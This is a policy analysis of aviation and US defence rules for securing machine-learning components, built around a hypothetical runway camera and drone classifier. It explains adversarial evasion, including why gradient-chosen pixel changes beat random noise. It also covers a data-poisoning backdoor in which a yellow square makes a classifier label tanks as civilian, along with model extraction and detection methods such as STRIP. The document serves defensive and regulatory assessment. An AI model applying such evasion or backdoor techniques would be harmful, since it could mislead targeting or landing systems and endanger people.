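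**Verification.** The applicant measures the model's accuracy, tests it against its requirements, and checks that it is stable across the whole operational design domain and robust in adverse conditions. A model is stable if a small change in its input changes its output only slightly.

Random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker in these tests. Suppose an image has a million pixels, each with the same small influence on the estimated runway position, and each pixel is made slightly lighter or darker by the same amount. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the total typically grows with the square root of the number of pixels. An attacker who knows the gradients can choose every direction so that the effects add up, which makes the total about 1,000 times larger. Pixels in real networks don't have such uniform effects, but a model can pass extensive noise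 testing and still be easy to fool. EASA's suggested method for the robustness objective refers to adversarial cases, so a regulator would have grounds to ask for tests with an optimised attack.

**Implementation on the target computer.** Developers usually have to convert the trained model before it can run on the aircraft. They may remove some connections or store the weights with less precision, and the onboard processor may do arithmetic slightly differently from the training computers. The applicant must assess each of these changes, develop the resulting software and hardware under the usual assurance process, and repeat the tests of performance, stability and robustness on the converted model. The repeat tests are also useful for security, because the conversion is another point at which someone could alter the weights.

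EASA has separate objectives for models that the applicant did not train itself. An applicant that buys a ready-made model must assess whether it suits the new use, look for unneeded functions and prepare to deactivate them. A backdoor is an unwanted function, but a supplier is unlikely to document it.

The assurance level determines how many of these objectives apply and how strictly. For airborne systems, that level corresponds to the design assurance level.

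### EASA's three security objectives

The concept paper has three objectives specifically on information security, numbered IS-01 to IS-03.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Evidence or method that EASA suggests |
|---|---|---|
| IS-01 | For each AI-based system and its datasets, "identify those information security risks with an impact on safety", and address threats that come from using machine learning | A security risk assessment that considers evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks |
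| IS-02 | "document a mitigation approach" for the machine-learning risks found under IS-01 | Protections specific to machine learning, added to the ordinary ones |
| IS-03 | "validate and verify the effectiveness of the security controls", reducing the risk to an acceptable level | Analysis, reviews and security-oriented robustness tests during development |

EASA refers applicants to *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a 2021 report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for both threats and protections. In an oracle attack, someone gives a model carefully chosen inputs and studies its outputs. EASA treats this mainly as preparation for evasion, poisoning or model extraction. An attacker could do this to the runway camera without access to an airliner, by buying a used unit and running it on a workbench.

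EASA's example of a test against poisoning is STRIP, in which a tester blends an input image with many unrelated images and checks how much the model's output varies. With an ordinary image, the output should vary because the blends hide different details. If the image contains a backdoor trigger, the model tends to give the same output every time. If the drone classifier, which is outside EASA's authority, were tested this way, it would label a tank with a yellow square on its turret "civilian vehicle" in blend after blend.

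STRIP was a slightly odd choice for EASA's purpose, which is to check a model before it enters service. It detects a trigger in an image that the tester already has, and if nobody has thought of yellow squares, the tester will have no image containing one. STRIP also relies on how much a classifier's labels vary, so it would need to be modified for the runway camera, which outputs positions rather than labels.

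EASA takes the acceptable level in IS-03 from the product's certification specification, but the specification for large aeroplanes contains no pass threshold for evasion. The objectives also do not state how large a pattern the runway camera must withstand, or how much effort a tester should spend looking for one. By comparison, iTeh's *prEN 18282*, a standards retailer's summary of a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, describes objective criteria for deciding whether a protection is adequate. It covers poisoned data, poisoned ready-made components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality.

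EASA accepts that no protection has proved effective in all cases, and warns that a learned system's defences may degrade faster than those of standard aviation technology. It therefore wants designers to assume that some unforeseen attack will succeed, and to make the system fail safely when it does. For the runway camera, this would mean the aircraft could still land, or climb away, after the model has been fooled. This seems to me the most useful advice in the security chapter, because it does not depend on predicting the attack.

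The chapter does not make clear whether its security objectives cover the painted pattern. EASA bases those objectives on AMC 20-42 and the rules about intentional unauthorised electronic interaction, which probably exclude paint. Yet its description of evasion covers any attacker who works on the model's inputs, whether or not the method is electronic. A regulator could therefore cite that description to require analysis of the pattern, even if an applicant had cited the electronic interaction rules to leave it out.

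If a product has a security assurance level, that level determines how strictly the three objectives apply. The applicant may have to satisfy an objective with independence, meaning that the developers are not the only ones checking their work, satisfy it without independence, or negotiate with the authority over what is enough. The runway camera therefore has two levels, one for the rigour of its learning assurance and one for that of its security work. A manufacturer that obtains a lower security level by citing the camera's backup guidance may also have less work to do on poisoning and evasion.

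### From the concept paper to binding rules

EASA's formal rulemaking started from the concept paper's second issue. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the task into a general framework, general guidance on how to comply, and adaptations for particular fields of aviation. EASA intends to amend Part-IS, among other regulations, so organisations' security duties could eventually mention AI as well.

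The first proposal is NPA 2025-07, from November 2025. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposal's requirements as independent of any particular technology. The group that helped develop them included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation was due to last three months, but comments closed in March 2026. EASA had still not published its responses by 10 September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). Ryan also described a second proposal, planned for 2026, as still to come. It is to apply the general framework to individual fields such as aircraft design and air traffic management.

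EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on the proposed third issue of its concept paper. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and facts. It also covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with the human user at a distance or absent. Nobody would then be in the cockpit to notice if the system placed the runway twenty metres to the left of its true position.

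The proposal exists partly because of the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk AI do not bind aircraft manufacturers directly, but Article 108 amends the EU's civil aviation regulation so that lawmakers writing new aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. One of these, Article 15, calls for protection, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. This gives EASA a legal reason to address attacks on learned components, although "take account of" leaves it considerable freedom over the details.

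The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to both the AI Act and the civil aviation regulation. The final law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The delay has no obvious direct effect on EASA's timetable. Article 108 concerns the content of future aviation rules and gives EASA no date for writing them. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, EASA already planned to spend 2024 to 2027 consolidating its guidance and making rules. EASA's September 2026 paper mentions the Act's phased application but no change to its own plans. The delay may still reduce the political pressure to finish quickly.

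### The FAA's roadmap and later work

The FAA has been more cautious, and its roadmap has no equivalent of EASA's detailed objectives. In February 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association noted that the draft roadmap did not specifically address cybersecurity. The draft limited the first uses of machine learning to low-risk applications and called for designs that protect the aircraft if a model fails, for example because it has learned improperly. Such a design would also limit the damage from some attacks, but only if the attacker cannot disable the protection along with the model.

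The FAA Reauthorization Act of May 2024 gave the agency exclusive authority within the federal government to make rules on the cybersecurity of aircraft, engines and propellers. It also required a committee on civil aviation cybersecurity, which first met in June 2025. The Aerospace Industries Association's December 2025 report recorded an FAA meeting on the AI roadmap and updates to the agency's cybersecurity issue papers, but no FAA policy on securing learned components.

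An American manufacturer of the runway camera could offer EASA's three objectives as a starting point when it negotiates its issue papers with the FAA. The FAA could accept them or ask for something else.

### The industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing a standard that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic could recognise. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It covers airborne and air traffic systems, and aircraft with or without a crew. Its central unit is the machine learning constituent, which is one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Developers apply the new standard to the constituent and existing standards to the rest of the system.

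The seventh draft, from August 2025, limited the first issue to models that learned from labelled examples and stopped learning before use. SAE International and EUROCAE say this avoids the risks of learning in operation. The runway camera and the drone classifier both meet these conditions, although the standard is for civil aviation. A later issue is to add techniques such as reinforcement learning.

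Developers also cannot use the standard if a failure would be so dangerous that their safety assessment calls for anything stricter than design assurance level C. The standard would therefore exclude the runway camera if false guidance from the camera alone could cause a catastrophic accident. But safety engineers may assign a lower level to one of several independent functions that prevent the same accident, so a separate comparison with radio and satellite guidance could bring the camera within the limit.

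The infected maintenance laptop undermines that argument, as it did the case for a lower security level, because the comparison may no longer be independent. The draft left information security out of scope, so a developer could follow it correctly without considering this possibility. Somebody would have to identify it in the security analysis under DO-326A and report the result to the safety team.

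Two further assumptions in the draft work well for accidents but badly for attacks. Under the draft, developers treat the supporting hardware, including sensors and data links, as ordinary hardware that fails at random, but an attacker who manipulates a sensor chooses the moment and the error. The draft also treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A model frozen for five years can become less secure as attackers learn better ways to fool it, which is the kind of degradation EASA warns about.

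Publication of ED-324 has slipped. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which lists the committee's work, now shows ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

### The industry's complaint and the answer to it

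The sharpest criticism of this work came in a February 2024 paper for the Aerospace Industries Association, written by specialists from GE Aerospace, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman, companies that would have to follow the standard. They complained that the committee was planning for unintentional errors and ignoring deliberate ones. They wanted it to add security immediately, so that the first issue of the standard would cover attacks.

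Besides data poisoning, the paper named three threats that existing guidance did not address. "Bias introduction" skews a model's output without controlling all of its behaviour. "Model logic threat" is the paper's term for extracting a deployed model and studying it to influence later training. "Model bypassing" creates conditions in which the system never runs the model. For example, an attacker might dazzle the runway camera so that the aircraft rejects the images and falls back on radio guidance that an accomplice is forging.

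The association asked for protection of models on aircraft and on the ground, and of the computers used to train them. It also raised a problem with models that take over human work. The certification system relies on the training and licence of, for example, an inspector who looks for cracks in a wing. It cannot rely on these when a model replaces the inspector, and there may be no certified software already doing that job whose rules could apply to the model.

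The companies had a commercial reason to want more security guidance. Regulators cannot approve an application without evidence that it is secure, and manufacturers could not tell what evidence would be enough. The association warned that the omission might delay the use of machine learning in aviation. Adding security could have delayed the standard too, which was a reasonable concern given that a draft without it drew 1,800 comments. Publishing the safety part first lets developers start on data and testing, but they may settle a model's design and training data before they learn what the security guidance requires, and both are expensive to change afterwards.

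The committee responded about seventeen months later, in July 2025, when its European half approved a security subgroup called SG9. Its remit is the certification and maintenance of AI-based aircraft and air traffic systems. In August, SG9 was still writing its charter. It planned to consult EASA, the FAA and other standards groups, and to analyse the gaps in existing security guidance. In December, the Aerospace Industries Association wrote that cybersecurity "needs more attention" in aviation's discussions of AI.

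EUROCAE now lists a draft report, presumably by SG9, on information security concerns in the development of AI-based aviation systems. It is due on the same day as ED-324. Judging by its title, the report will assess the concerns but will not give manufacturers a method for showing compliance.

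## How the US Department of Defense authorises AI systems

Civil regulators are still deciding how a manufacturer should show that a learned component is secure. The US Department of Defense already applies its compulsory software security procedure to AI, with some adjustments. Before the drone with the classifier can fly a mission, a named official has to accept its cybersecurity risk in a written authorisation to operate (ATO).

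A system gets an ATO through the Risk Management Framework, which NIST wrote for federal agencies and the FAA also uses for its air traffic systems. The Department of Defense's version is Instruction 8510.01, *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022). It covers weapons and stand-alone systems as well as office networks, so even a missile with no radio needs an authorisation.

### The Risk Management Framework, step by step

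The first of the framework's seven steps is preparation. The authorising official sets the system's boundary, which for the drone might enclose the aircraft's computers, the radio and the ground station. The programme's staff then list the information the system handles and assess how a cyberattack could affect its missions.

Next, the system owner categorises the system by judging how much harm would follow if its information leaked, became false or became unavailable. The owner rates each kind of loss as low, moderate or high, using the scale in CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the interagency Committee on National Security Systems. The drone would rate high for integrity, because a false label could lead an operator to attack civilians. It might rate moderate for availability, since operators can still look at the images themselves. The department wants risk ratings to reflect the most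 severe threat to any single component, so a programme should not average a weak classifier's risk with the lower risks of other components.

The category determines a starting set of controls, which are individual safeguards such as limits on who can change the software. CNSSI 1253 takes them from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53. The owner then tailors the set to the system. For example, a control that locks an idle screen suits the ground station but not the aircraft. Department of Defense guidance on its business software describes such tailoring as the norm. The authorising official approves the resulting security plan, and engineers implement it and record any departures.

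An assessor then checks whether the controls work. The authorising official chooses the assessor, decides how independent that person must be, and approves the assessment plan. The assessor can use results from the developers' tests and from military trials. Any remaining weaknesses go into a plan of action and milestones, which lists a remedy and a date for each.

The official receives the security plan, the assessment report and the plans of action, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The official may grant an authorisation to operate (ATO), grant an ATO with conditions, give temporary permission to test, or refuse. If the risk is high or very high, the chief information officer of the military department or agency concerned must first record agreement or disagreement.

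Authorising officials must work for the government and have expertise in the technology involved. Their staff can do most of the preparation, but the officials cannot delegate the decision. The department wants these officials to come from the senior leadership of the organisations responsible for the mission, and not only from information technology offices, so that they weigh military need as well as security.

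After approval, the programme monitors the system and reviews its controls at least once a year. The official can downgrade or revoke the authorisation at any time.

An authorisation package can look thorough and still be a poor guide to security. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the department, has complained that writing the framework's core documents became an exercise in compliance rather than performance and caused significant delays and extra costs. The danger for a learned component is that the documents are all in order but don't describe what the model learned.

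### The AI tailoring guide

In July 2024 the department published advice on applying the framework to AI. It revised that advice in version 2 of the *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, dated 14 July 2025. The Department of War's online library still listed the guide in July 2026 but gave no version number or date, so a newer edition may exist.

The 47-page guide adds few obligations. Most of its appendix consists of controls from CNSSI 1253, arranged by stage of an AI system's life, and each programme decides which are appropriate and feasible. Instruction 8510.01 still requires the system to be assessed and authorised. A programme that leaves out a control must explain the omission in its security plan, and any resulting unmitigated risk goes into the plan of action. The guide does not apply retroactively, but the department wants programmes to use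 it when they upgrade older systems and in their annual reviews.

Version 2's main addition is a separate column of controls for AI models. Some of these, such as automatic logout after inactivity, a limit on failed logons and an emergency shutoff, make sense for the computers around a model but not for a file of weights. Others, such as provenance records and protection against tampering, are more useful. The department calls the appendix only "a reasonable starting point".

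The guide contains no performance criteria, so it does not state how accurate the drone classifier has to be. The department leaves those criteria to its Responsible AI Toolkit and to the organisations that use each system. The guide also leaves out zero trust, an approach in which a network checks every request instead of trusting whoever is already inside. The stated reason is that zero trust helps protect data whether or not AI is involved. This is reasonable, but a programme that relied on the guide alone would miss a major part of the department's network security policy.

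### An authorisation for the computer, an assessment for the model

For security purposes, the department divides an AI system into an infrastructure layer and a model. The infrastructure layer needs an ATO. It includes the hardware and software that host the model, such as computing power, storage and network connections. On the drone, it consists of the onboard computer, its operating system and the programs that deliver images to the classifier.

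The model does not need its own ATO. Instruction 8510.01 exempts technologies below the level of a whole system, such as a single program or piece of hardware, and instead requires a shorter review called "Assess Only". The department puts AI models in this category. The results of the review go into the authorisation package of the system that hosts the model.

The computers used for training also need an authorisation to operate (ATO). This is a strength of the military procedure, because an attacker who controls those computers can alter a model before anyone installs it. A drone programme may therefore need one ATO for the computers that train its classifier and another for the aircraft.

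The department keeps its detailed Assess Only instructions on a website that requires official credentials, so outsiders can read only the outline. Staff may also find it hard to tell which review applies, and the Department of the Army's *Risk Management Framework Entrance Criteria Guidance* (2025) uses case scenarios to help them decide between Assess Only and a full authorisation.

The guide calls for several kinds of evidence about a model. Each helps somewhat against attackers, but all of them could fail to reveal a fault that the model learned from its data.

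| Evidence | What it would record for the drone classifier | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition source and training background | The contractor, any ready-made network it started from, and the origin of the images | Doctored images in a collection from a genuine supplier |
| Software bill of materials | The code libraries packed with the model, and their versions | Anything the model learned, since weights are not libraries |
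| Scan results | Published vulnerabilities in those libraries | A backdoor in the weights, which has no entry in a vulnerability database |
| Integrity checks and code review | Whether the file matches the developers' release, and whether the code has known kinds of mistake | Faults in the data from before the release |
| Test and evaluation results | Accuracy, and the outcome of any security tests | Triggers and patterns that the testers did not try |
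| Change management records | Who replaced which version, when and why | A harmful change that went through the proper channels |

The guide describes a model as "an algorithm and data set", which leaves out the weights, the part that the drone carries and an enemy would steal. This is probably a drafting mistake, because the department includes the weights in its instructions for disposing of old systems. A programme should still name the weights in its security plan.

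Data scientists supply the training records and test results, and the cybersecurity team assesses the model. The security control assessor reviews this material together with the evidence about the host computer. The authorising official signs an authorisation for the whole system, not for the model alone.

### The drone classifier and its winter update

In a hypothetical example, a contractor has trained the classifier on 400,000 images, and the drone programme applies for an ATO. The cybersecurity team scans the software and finds a serious vulnerability in the library that decodes camera images, so engineers replace the library. The guide then requires them to retest the model, because repairs to the surrounding software can affect the model's behaviour. The new library might change pixel values slightly, causing the model to classify some hard-to-identify trucks as tanks.

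The retest goes well, and the classifier labels 94% of the test objects correctly. The team adds the model's evidence to the package for the aircraft's computers. The one remaining weakness is that the removable drives do not encrypt their contents, and replacements will take four months to arrive. The authorising official grants an ATO with conditions, and the plan of action records the unencrypted drives and the delivery date for their replacements.

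That autumn, the contractor retrains the classifier with 20,000 extra pictures of vehicles in snow. The new model runs on the same computer and sends its labels to the same screen. According to the Department of Defense, adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation. The cybersecurity team carries out another Assess Only review, and the official decides whether the system's risk posture has changed. If it has, the system should go through authorisation again.

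The winter version would probably avoid this, but a model that needed a new processor and a permanent satellite link probably would not, because both would give attackers new ways in. The guide sets no numerical threshold, so officials could reasonably disagree about cases in between, such as the same network retrained by a new subcontractor.

This test for a new authorisation does little against data poisoning. If the 20,000 winter pictures included the enemy's 200 doctored pictures of tanks with yellow squares, the scans and the bill of materials would be identical to those for a clean model. The other 19,800 pictures might even raise accuracy to 95%. The official would see a routine improvement with no apparent change in risk and no sign of the backdoor.

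The training background would provide the best clue if it showed that some of the images came from a new source, but someone would still have to ask who had checked them. A cautious official could require an independent test set for each retrained model and an inspection of all new images. Inspecting 20,000 images would be a modest job. The guide permits these measures but does not require them.

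Other programmes could then inherit the problem. The department encourages reciprocity, in which one programme reuses another's evidence to avoid repeating the work. It tells the second programme to check that the evidence suits its own use, but rereading the same test results would not reveal the yellow square. For systems that serve the whole department, a central committee can accept the risk for all its organisations, and under Instruction 8510.01 the receiving organisation may not refuse to deploy the system after that.

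### Accepting the risk without answering for the model

The guide states that authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. This is sensible because an official who understands network security may know little about target recognition, and the department has separate testers for that. If officials each set their own accuracy requirement, the same classifier might be acceptable on one drone and unacceptable on another for reasons unrelated to security. The extra work could also slow a procedure that already has a reputation for delay.

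A successful attack on a model looks like poor performance. Suppose an image classifier labels 94% of ordinary images correctly, but only 40% of images in which testers have added camouflage patterns designed to fool it. The cybersecurity team may treat the 40% as an accuracy problem, while the testers may treat the patterns as an enemy attack outside their written requirement, so neither team may address the weakness. The authorising official could then sign a package that mentions the 40% only in an annex or not at all.

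An official would have the authority to prevent this. Instruction 8510.01 requires officials to inform operators of the potential effects of risks that the programme has not fully mitigated. The guide lists evasion as a threat to deployed AI, so the official could insist that the programme treat the 40% as a security weakness and include it in the plan of action. The department also calls for tests in realistic, contested conditions, which would help produce such figures. But it acknowledges that there is no general answer to how much evidence is enough, and no rule requires an official to ask for the figure.

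A better rule would treat any result from a test with a deliberate attacker as cybersecurity evidence, and require the official to either accept that result explicitly or refuse the authorisation. Testers could remain responsible for ordinary accuracy. The rule would not make the classifier harder to fool, but it would make one person responsible for deciding whether 40% is good enough.

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) publishes a page of self-assessment questions called *Risk Management*. The questions require organisations to identify their authorising official and consider whether they regularly audit and stress-test their defences. They do not cover who decides what to do when the model itself performs badly under attack.

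### The 2025 construct

In September 2025 the Department of War (2025), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It said that officials using the old framework had relied too heavily on "static checklists and manual processes", which left systems vulnerable and delayed their delivery. The construct is meant to replace occasional assessments with automated, continuous ones.

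The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboarding and operations. Automated monitoring starts during onboarding, and staff use real-time dashboards and alerts to detect attacks during operations. The construct's ten principles include automation, a focus on the most important controls, reuse of assessments between systems, and the ability to keep operating under attack.

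The Department of Defense's Cyber Security Risk Management Construct keeps much of the earlier risk management framework, although Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) presented it as a new system. The department's official chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, places the existing steps in the new phases. Preparation, categorisation and control selection fall under design, implementation under build, assessment under test, authorisation under onboarding, and monitoring under operations.

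Instruction 8510.01 was also still on CSIAC's policy chart in November 2025, six weeks after the announcement, and in the Department of War's library in July 2026. A drone programme that started in 2026 would probably plan its work around the five phases while still producing a security plan, an assessment report and an authorisation decision.

Continuous monitoring could be a clear improvement for the drone's ordinary software. If researchers discovered a flaw in the image library, the programme might learn of it within hours instead of at the next annual review. Monitoring would help much less with the yellow square. Monitoring software can check that the classifier is running and that its file has not changed, but someone has to compare the classifier's labels with what was on the ground to find errors.

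The department had already begun to move in this direction with continuous authorisation, which depends on constant monitoring and active defence. In the 2025 guide, it said it had yet to define the requirements and criteria for AI systems. Those criteria matter more now that the construct makes constant authorisation a general goal. Without them, a programme could update a model often and monitor the rest of the system closely, but leave the model's answers unmonitored.

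### What Congress ordered for 2026

Congress gave the department several deadlines for AI security in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The main provisions are U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), on a department-wide policy, and U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), on a security framework that will also bind contractors. A shorter provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), covers training.

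| Section | What the department must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512(a) | Develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for AI systems and models | 180 days after enactment, or 16 June 2026 |
| 1512(c) | Review its current practices and report the gaps to Congress | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513(a) | Develop a security framework for the AI it acquires | None in the text |
| 1513(b) | Require contractors to follow the framework | None in the text |
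| 1513(e) | Update Congress on progress | 180 days after enactment, or 16 June 2026 |
| 1515 | Include AI in cybersecurity training | One year after enactment, or 18 December 2026 |

The section 1512 policy must address threats specific to AI, including tampering with models, model extraction, supply chain attacks and malicious code in saved model files. It must also contain standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The policy could make some of the guide's suggestions mandatory.

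Section 1513 covers data poisoning. An April summary by the Congressional Research Service (2026) places data poisoning and counterfeit parts in section 1512, but neither is on that section's list. The difference matters because the section 1512 policy had a deadline and the section 1513 framework does not. The department could still cover data poisoning in the policy, since the list is not exhaustive and includes supply chain attacks.

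Neither section mentions evasion. Section 1513 covers "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems", but someone who paints a misleading pattern on a tank to fool a drone has not tampered with the drone. The civil aviation rules on electronic attack have much the same problem. The department should name evasion explicitly rather than leave room for dispute over whether it is covered.

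Section 1513 would most affect the contractor that trains the drone classifier. The framework must cover a model's weights, source code, training data and evaluation software. Congress told the department to write the requirements into its procurement rules, and Lawfare expects them to apply to all relevant contracts. The strictest requirements apply to the systems that skilled attackers are most likely to want, and must offer protection similar to that of national security systems. The department also has to weigh the security benefits of the requirements against how much they would slow AI development, so contractors will have a legal basis for opposing expensive controls.

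Congress wanted the framework to extend existing schemes where possible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks the security of defence contractors. Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* calls the order for a framework an important first. In July 2026, however, the Department of War's library listed a memo on suspending the second phase of CMMC, and in August the department was collecting ideas for reforming the scheme. The department may have to either wait for that reform or build the AI requirements on rules that are about to change.

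A month after the June deadline, the same library page listed the 2025 AI guide but no department-wide AI security policy. This is weak evidence that the policy was late, because the department keeps some memos behind a login and could have issued the policy elsewhere. The August report goes to the armed services committees, and section 1512 does not require anyone to publish it.

The department issued a related memo on 28 July 2026. *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memo sets minimum standards for the organisations that monitor and defend the department's networks, and that it also covers AI systems. Those organisations must triage an incident within 72 hours and report it to US Cyber Command within 24 hours. A classifier that has been fooled raises no alarm by itself, so these time limits will help only if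 someone recognises a run of strange labels as a possible attack.

Another provision could help clarify who is responsible for a model's performance. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* requires the department to set up a team from several of its offices and develop a standard way of assessing AI models. According to the Institute for Law & AI, department-wide guidelines for buying future models are to follow. If the assessment includes performance under attack, authorising officials will have a common figure to consider. If it covers only ordinary accuracy, the drone classifier could pass with 94%, and still no one would be responsible for the 40% figure under attack.

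Subcommittee proposals for fiscal year 2027, which were not law, suggest that Congress wants both more caution and faster deployment. A House Armed Services Committee document includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

### NIST's control overlays for AI

In August 2025, a month after the department revised its guide, NIST published a concept paper proposing a series of "overlays" for securing AI systems. An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 control catalogue to one kind of technology, so that each programme doesn't have to work out the changes for itself. The proposed overlays covered several uses, including generative AI, AI agents and predictive AI. The drone classifier is an example of predictive AI. Another overlay was meant for AI developers and would suit the contractor's training computers.

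The military could adopt such overlays fairly easily. Instruction 8510.01 makes NIST's publications the authoritative guidelines for the framework, and the department already distributes overlays to its programmes. A programme could also borrow from NIST's work when it tailors its own controls. NIST's controls would become compulsory across the department only if the department, or the committee that issues CNSSI 1253, adopted them.

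A good overlay could correct the guide's odder choices, such as applying logout rules to a file of model weights, and explain how an assessor should apply a general control to training data. For example, an assessor could assess a provenance control by confirming the supplier's name, or by tracing a sample of images back to the flights that produced them. The second check would have a fair chance of exposing fabricated data, such as two hundred fake images of tanks.

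## Additional requirements for AI in weapons and military aircraft

An authorisation to operate means only that an official has accepted a drone's cybersecurity risk. Separate rules cover whether the drone may choose targets for its missiles, whether its software is safe enough, and whether it is fit to fly. Some of these rules make a named official responsible for how an AI model performs against an enemy.

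### Directive 3000.09 and the armed drone

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It binds the whole department and covers weapons that select targets or help an operator select them. It excludes unarmed platforms, so a drone that only takes pictures is exempt, even if an artillery unit fires based on the drone's labels. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. The classifier on an unarmed drone might then need the same scrutiny as one on an armed drone.

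Suppose the drone carries missiles. The directive calls it semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, and autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further help from an operator. If the operator orders an attack on one particular column of enemy tanks, the weapon is semi-autonomous, because that column is a specific group. If the order is to attack any tank in the valley, the weapon is autonomous, because the operator has selected only a type of target and the classifier determines which vehicles are hit.

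Some weapons count as semi-autonomous even though nobody can intervene after launch. A missile with a camera and no radio can qualify if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. The missile's model may still have to distinguish a tank from a bus in the last few seconds of flight.

The 2012 edition of the directive barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from selecting new targets by itself if it lost communications, for example through jamming. The 2023 edition omits this rule, but the omission has limited effect because a drone that can choose its own targets when jammed has an autonomous mode and so does not count as semi-autonomous. The 2023 edition also requires a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area to break off or get further input from an operator. A jammed drone in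 that position has to break off because it cannot reach an operator.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff both before formal development and before fielding. Before fielding, they must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, and that someone is monitoring for changes in its environment and data inputs.

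Semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive weapons supervised by an operator are exempt from this review. The drone would be exempt as long as an operator selected every target. Its classifier could therefore reach the front line without any of the three officials asking how easily an enemy could fool it, although the directive's testing requirements would still apply.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Including countermeasures is useful for machine learning because an enemy could undermine the grounds for approval without any change to the weapon's software, for example by painting tanks with a pattern that fools a drone's classifier. Officials would still have to decide whether the new pattern made a substantial difference.

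The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a significant loophole. It also cites a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the first edition, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the exemptions were wide enough to cover almost everything. Either way, the department had little practical experience with the review when it revised the procedure.

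### What the directive requires against deliberate attack

The armed services must design AI in weapons to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work against adaptive opponents who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The Department of Defense wrote in the 2012 edition that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked against adaptive adversaries. The later wording is more accurate about what testing can achieve, and the reference to countermeasures gives testers a better idea of what to try.

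The directive covers painted patterns more clearly than the civil aviation rules do. Its definition of failure includes the effects of decoys, spoofing and other enemy countermeasures, electronic or not. The definition also includes enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain, which would cover a contractor's poisoned training images. But the directive does not use the terms "evasion" or "data poisoning", so a programme could comply with its general wording without testing for either. The directive addresses model extraction mainly through its requirement for anti-tamper measures.

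The directive contains no minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so it does not determine whether the drone is acceptable if camouflage patterns cut the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 40%. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities that include such thresholds.

Testers must confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly on new input data, a requirement that fits learned components particularly well. If a crew discovered that yellow squares caused a classifier to mislabel tanks as civilian vehicles, the contractor could collect pictures of such tanks, label them correctly and retrain the classifier. But an enemy who expected this could plant doctored pictures among the new ones, and a contractor with three days to deliver would have little time to find them. A programme that tests how quickly it can retrain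 a model should also test how well it checks the new data at that speed.

### Revisions and pressure for speed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. A new edition could change any of the requirements above, so programmes need to check which edition applies to them. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, because people still disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

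The memorandum's less prominent orders may matter more for attacks on models. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to send White House officials standard methods for testing AI and a strategy for managing its risks, with guidance on baseline security practices, for review before publication. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A test method based on that definition would have to cover more than ordinary weather and tanks. Some of the methods may be classified, in which case a contractor might learn what score a system needs to pass, but outsiders would not.

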